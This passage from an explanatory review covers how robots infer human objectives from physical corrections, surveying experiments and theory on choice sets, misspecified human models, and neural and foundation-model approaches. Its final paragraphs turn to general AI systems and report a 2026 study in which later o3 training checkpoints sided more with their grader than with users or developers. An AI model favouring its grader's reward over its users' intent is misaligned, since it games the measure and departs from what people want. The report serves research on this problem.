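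In the first experiment, 15 people corrected simulated robots, shown as moving points in a web browser, by choosing a robot and steering it with the arrow keys. The reward had four features: reaching the goal, avoiding a danger zone, travelling a short distance and, when there were two robots, keeping a constant distance between them. The robots began by heading for the wrong goal. Li and colleagues collected five episodes for the one-robot version and five for the two-robot version, in which participants could correct only one robot at a time.

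The sequence model was the most accurate in both versions, but with one robot, the final trajectory alone did about as well, because people could steer the robot almost perfectly and the result showed what they wanted. With two robots, the final-trajectory method became much less accurate. Li and colleagues explain that even a person who corrects the robots as well as possible cannot produce a final trajectory that identifies the objective. The one-robot result shows that the final trajectory may be enough when the person can finish correcting the robot and the robot can wait until then.

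The second experiment used the grocery bag and two real Franka Emika Panda arms. Nine people each corrected the arms in five episodes, and the robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates. The robot began with the wrong destination and without knowing that the bag was full.

| Method | Accuracy | Equivalent number of episodes out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | 82.22% | 37 |
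| Independent corrections | 31.11% | 14 |
| Final trajectory only | 53.33% | 24 |

The episode counts are calculated from the percentages. Random guessing among three candidates would be right a third of the time, or in 15 episodes, so the robot that treated corrections as independent did no better than guessing.

With this baseline, the correct objective sometimes began with a high probability and then lost it as more corrections arrived, because the baseline repeatedly counted the unavoidable squeeze as evidence that the person didn't care about the bag. Under the sequence model, the correct objective remained more probable than the alternatives when Li and colleagues combined the results from all participants. The model's accuracy was 82.22%, so it still chose the wrong objective in about eight episodes.

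Because the three methods differed only in their likelihood functions, and not in their planners or ways of storing beliefs, the gap is good evidence that the treatment of the sequence mattered. The independent baseline differs from the 2017 rule, however, which adds up differences in features. Under that rule, if the arms in the worked example simply kept to the bent path between pushes, the second push would restore the weight on the bag's shape that the first had removed. A real robot using the rule would replan between pushes, so the two changes would not cancel as neatly. The 31.11% score therefore measures the independence assumption in a Bayesian method with three candidates, not how the earlier robot would have done with the same bag.

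The conditions also favoured the sequence model. As in the 2017 study, participants worked toward an assigned objective, which here was always among the candidates. Li and colleagues also asked them to make the robot behave as well as possible with as little effort as possible, and D rewards both. People without these instructions might push more than necessary, or give up once the bag was roughly in the right place.

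In this task, corrections were also bound to depend on one another. Using such a task is a fair way to show that the independence assumption can fail badly, but it does not show how often the assumption fails in ordinary use. For example, when a single robot arm holds a mug too high, there may be only one push to interpret.

Li and colleagues report no significance test, and nine people is a small sample. The accuracies also varied, with reported spreads of about 22 percentage points for the sequence model, 27 for independent corrections and 13 for the final trajectory. If those are standard deviations across participants, a rough calculation puts the sequence model's lead over the final-trajectory method at about three standard errors, and its lead over independent corrections is larger. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, though the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.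 Li and colleagues don't give the values of α and λ, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on choosing them well.

They measured only whether the robot identified the right objective, so the experiments don't show whether more accurate inference saves people effort or gets the groceries to the table in better condition.

### Beyond a short list of candidates

In a footnote to their journal paper, Losey and colleagues describe Li's work, which Losey co-authored, as extending their approach to corrections that are interconnected, and therefore not conditionally independent. This is accurate about the likelihood, but the 2021 method can only choose from a list that someone has drawn up beforehand, while the 2017 rule can reach any combination of weights with one small calculation per push. Elsewhere, Losey and colleagues call an older method that switches between a few ready-made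 reward functions a simplified instance of their own approach. Li's experiments are also restricted to a few ready-made reward functions.

Li (2023) acknowledges this limit in *Learning to Adapt for Intelligent Robot Behavior*, the doctoral dissertation that reprints the work. The experiments used only a discrete set of candidates, inference time grows in proportion to their number, and Li left continuous reward weights for future work. The number of candidates grows quickly. Ten possible values for each of four weights would make 10,000 candidates, compared with three in the grocery experiment, and each would need its own search for D*.

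Li also notes that most of the dissertation's work on adapting to people assumes that their preferences stay fixed, although people adapt and change. This assumption matters particularly for a method that joins corrections together. If someone pushes the bag to the left and then decides that the right side was better, the sequence model will fit one objective to both pushes. Setting α below 1 gives the older push less weight, but the model has no way to represent that the person changed their mind.

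## Tests of the assumptions and the move to larger robot models, 2020 to 2026

Li's sequence model dropped the independence assumption but still treats the person as noisily rational. It also relies on a guess, built into D*, about what else the person could have done. Since 2020, researchers have studied what happens when that guess or the model of the person is wrong, and have built methods that assume less.

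### What else the person could have done

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made this guess an explicit part of the mathematics. They treat human behaviour as a choice from a choice set C, the options the robot assumes the person was choosing among. A grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, since rewards apply to trajectories and not to pushes or buttons. The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is

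P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. This is the noisily rational model, with its reliability multiplier β, written to cover demonstrations, corrections and proxy rewards.

| What the person does | Options the robot assumes | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible trajectory | That trajectory |
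| Corrects a moving arm | Every displacement of the arm at that moment | The current plan, bent to include the displacement |
| Writes a proxy reward | Every proxy the designer might have written | What the robot does in training under that proxy |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot, or finishing the plan |

A robot can learn from a person pressing its off switch, even though the press has no reward of its own. Because the person could have left the robot running, the robot can infer that stopping was better than finishing the plan.

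The meaning of a push also depends on the choice set. If the only alternative was to leave the plan alone, a push that lowers a mug by 10 cm shows only that the lower path is better. If the person could have moved the arm by any amount, the push is also evidence that 10 cm was better than 5 or 15.

Jeon and colleagues combine several inputs by multiplying the inputs' likelihoods, which again assumes that the inputs are independent given the reward. Li's method fits the same scheme if a whole series of pushes counts as one option. Jeon and colleagues add that the type of input is also a choice. For example, someone who switches a robot off instead of nudging it presumably thought that a nudge would not be enough.

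The robot usually has to guess the choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied what happens when the guess is too large or too small. In their example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick spills 75% of a cup of coffee even on their best attempt.

In an invented example, the robot considers only two objectives, keeping the coffee and spilling it, and initially gives each a probability of 50%. The reward is the fraction of coffee kept or spilled, depending on the objective, and β is 4. If the robot thinks the person could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, it infers a 12% probability that they wanted to keep the coffee. If it knows that the only alternative was to spill everything, the probability is 73%. If it assumes the person had no alternative, the probability stays at 50%.

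Jonnavittula and Losey proved the general pattern assuming that the person always makes the best available choice, that the robot's choice set includes what the person actually did, and that no two trajectories have the same reward. At worst, a robot that overestimates the person's options becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. The robot that underestimates them never rules out the true reward, because the person's best available trajectory is also the best in any smaller set that contains it.

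They therefore recommend that the robot underestimate what people can do. Waiting for people to reveal their limits takes too long, because people who are trying to teach seldom give their worst demonstrations. Even with only two options and a β of 5, the chance of seeing the worse option in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their robot instead builds a choice set from variations on each demonstration: noisier versions, versions with fewer joystick commands, and versions that hold the same command for longer.

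Ten students then taught a seven-joint arm three tasks that they could not demonstrate properly. In one, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The robot with the small choice set estimated the reward more accurately than one that modeled people as able to demonstrate anything, and its motion was closer to what the participants wanted. The researchers had designed the tasks to exceed people's abilities, so the advantage may be smaller with skilled users. Li's grocery task similarly limited participants to correcting one arm at a time. A robot that modeled them as able to move both at once could reasonably have treated the squeeze as deliberate.

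### When the model of the person is wrong

Even with the right choice set, a robot can be wrong about how people choose. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated several kinds of irrational people and compared a robot that knew how each one was irrational with one that assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further off. A robot that assumes they saw both infers that the nearby reward is not much smaller.

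Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in a robot's model of people can lead to a large error in the reward it infers. This matters because no model of people will be perfect. Their result covers any problem with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions. They construct a hypothetical person who differs from the robot's model as little as one likes, in every state and under every reward. The squared distance between that person's true reward weights and those the robot infers is still more than half of the largest possible.

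The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the robot happened to record. Real habits are unlikely to line up with a recording in this way, and Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[D_KL(person ‖ model)]

Here θ̃ is the robot's estimate and θ* the true weights. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the expected squared error.

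The result requires that exactly one set of weights fit the data best, and that the logarithm of each action's probability curve downward in the weights by at least a constant c. The second condition means, roughly, that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

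A linear bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a person who discounts the future by γ* when the robot assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, this limit is 100, which is so high that it excludes almost nothing.

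The experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the robot's model from near-perfect play toward this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. However, the unknown reward was a single number, the pad's position, and one program represented all ten people.

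Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked instead whether a robot with unlimited data would learn a reward that recommends the right behaviour. They compared policies, which are rules for choosing an action in every situation. A robot that assumes noisy rationality will learn a reward that identifies the best policies correctly as long as the real person gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. This condition allows many kinds of carelessness. If the robot must also rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β, because a wrong β just multiplies every reward by a constant. A robot that assumes people are perfectly optimal is sure to learn a suitable reward only if that assumption is exactly right.

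None of the standard models guarantees that a robot will identify the optimal policies correctly if it is wrong about how people discount the future or how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far the learned reward can be from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which the rewards are nearly unrelated.

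This can happen because some parts of a reward do not affect behaviour. Suppose a reward function adds a bonus when a person arrives at a place and subtracts it when they leave, adjusted for discounting. The two terms cancel, so observing the person can never reveal the bonus. If the bonus is 1,000 and the discount factor is wrong by 0.01, a difference of 10 remains, which may outweigh everything the person cares about.

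Skalse and Abate also proved that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does under noisy rationality, even a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. For example, someone choosing between an option with a certain feature and one without it picks the first 50.25% of the time if the feature's weight is 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if the weight is −0.01. An error of half a percentage point in measuring their choices can therefore make one weight look like the other.

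The same example explains part of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues, who measure the distance between the weights. That distance is only 0.02 here, even though the two rewards rank the options in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also exclude hidden bonuses by requiring a single best answer, while Skalse and Abate allow them and look for the worst case. Mistaking 0.01 for −0.01 would leave the person only slightly worse off, so Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out a guarantee but does not imply that robots will usually fail.

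Hidden bonuses are a more serious problem, but only if the robot can represent them. A robot with weights for a mug's height and tilt usually can't represent them, but one whose reward is a neural network might. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could remove some of their counterexamples, provided the set still includes the true reward. A short list of features offers this protection only if it includes everything the person cares about.

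### Using only the direction, or no preset features

*Learning From Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2022) assumes less about people by using only the direction of a push and ignoring how hard they push. Suppose a mug is 12 cm above the table and should be at 10 cm. A downward push of 3 cm brings it closer to the right height, but a push of 5 cm leaves it further away than before. Overcorrecting gets easier as the robot approaches the right motion, although the direction of the push is still right.

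Their condition is that a correction a must point, at least roughly, toward lower cost:

⟨−∇J(u, θ*), a⟩ > 0

J is the cost under the person's true weights and u is the robot's current series of commands. Half of all possible corrections satisfy the condition, however close the robot is to the ideal. Each correction gives a linear inequality that the true weights must satisfy, which cuts away part of the region where they could lie. The robot's next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. With r weights, every cut removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, so after k corrections the volume is at most (1 − 1/r)^k of the original.

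This convergence result requires the true weights to lie in the starting region and every correction to meet the condition. Since the robot never restores a region it has cut away, one push in the wrong direction can permanently exclude the true weights. Jin and colleagues allow the robot to average several corrections before updating, which makes the method more tolerant of mistaken corrections. Averaging might also help with the grocery bag, where the first push makes things worse until the second corrects the problem. Even when the remaining region has a small volume, it can be long and thin, which leaves some weights uncertain.

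Seventeen people tried the method in two simulated games. In the robot-arm game they needed an average of 3.66 corrections per successful round, compared with 11.21 for a method that also used magnitude. In the quadrotor game the averages were 3.27 and 12.20. Participants used a keyboard, and the comparison method measured the size of a correction by how long they held down a key. People may control the force of a real push better than the length of a key press, so the gap could be smaller on a physical arm.

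Jin and colleagues still give the robot its features in advance. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) replaced the weighted features with small neural networks that map the robot's state directly to a reward. They trained the networks to score a demonstration above randomly bent versions of it, and a corrected stretch of motion above both the original stretch and bent versions of the correction. When a person ranks two trajectories, the preferred one has to score higher. Comparing people's input only with nearby alternatives amounts to assuming a small choice set.

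This method does not model the links between separate corrections. The training loss adds a separate term for each correction, so if a person squeezes the grocery bag in one intervention and repairs it in another, the network learns that the squeeze itself was an improvement. If both movements fall within one intervention, the network scores them together. *Learning Task Skills and Goals Simultaneously from Physical Interaction* (Chen, Mun and colleagues, 2023), which proposes inferring from pushes how much a person wants poured, also assumes that each human action is independent of earlier ones, given the goal and the current state.

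Mehta and Losey tested their method with 15 people in three groups of five, each of which taught a real robot arm one task: carrying a cup near the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. Participants gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences, and also taught the arm with three other methods that used no preset features. The new method had lower regret than all three when the task was keeping away from the person, and than two of them on the other tasks (p < 0.05). Five people per task is a very small sample, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the new training loss from that of mixing three kinds of input.

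Mehta and Losey also used simulated people to compare their neural network with robots that have preset features. When those robots had every relevant feature, the neural network matched them on one task and did worse than at least one of them on the other two. When the robots had none of the relevant features, the neural network did better on all three tasks. In another simulation, a robot that lacked one of three features got worse as it received more preferences, because it kept attributing them to the two features it had. Removing preset features therefore helps with unexpected tasks but can worsen performance on familiar ones. Mehta and Losey warn that their robot may learn unsafe motions unless a designer sets limits.

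### Language models and robot foundation models

One advantage of named features is that people can talk about them. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to interpret what people say while they correct a simulated car. The model estimates which features a remark refers to and how their weights should change, and the robot combines these estimates with the physical correction to infer an explicit reward. In simulation, this reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using corrections alone. Fifteen people also tried the system and preferred the behaviour it learned. In the coffee cup example, a remark about height could help the robot ignore an accidental tilt.

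Robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on many tasks, can use corrections without inferring what the person values. The robotics company Physical Intelligence described one in *π\*0.6* (2025). The model turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and it learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and interventions in which an operator takes over by remote control. People label attempts as successes or failures, and a second network learns from the labels to estimate how close the robot is to finishing the task. The model then learns to favour actions that turned out better than expected. Its training treats every operator action during an intervention as good.

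The corrections thus train the policy directly. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. These figures don't measure whether the robot has understood someone's preferences about how to do the work.

Treating every intervention as good is a stronger assumption than noisy rationality. It suits trained operators better than someone who tips a cup while pushing the robot's arm. It avoids the false inference in the grocery task, since a policy can copy a squeeze and the repair that follows without estimating the bag's value. But a copied repair may not transfer to a bag of a different shape, whereas a robot that had learned that the person wanted the bag intact could plan a new repair.

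### From a few features to a general system

The grocery robot had three candidate objectives, and the mug robot had a handful of weights. Nobody could write such a list for a system that answers questions, writes software and acts on people's behalf, because the relevant considerations change with every task. A neural network can learn a reward without a list, but then many more rewards fit the same evidence and differ in situations the evidence doesn't cover.

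Corrections also depend on what people notice. Someone sitting beside a robot arm can see that the mug is too high, so the robot can fairly safely interpret no push as acceptance. If a system writes a long program with a subtle security flaw, the user may accept it only because they haven't seen the flaw. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the system would be wrong about the choice set, since a person can't choose to correct a flaw they don't know about.

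Inferring an objective also does not guarantee that a system will act on it. In the mug robot, new weights directly change what the planner optimises. Training a neural network with a reward reinforces behaviour that scores well, but the network may come to pursue something else that scored equally well in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader.
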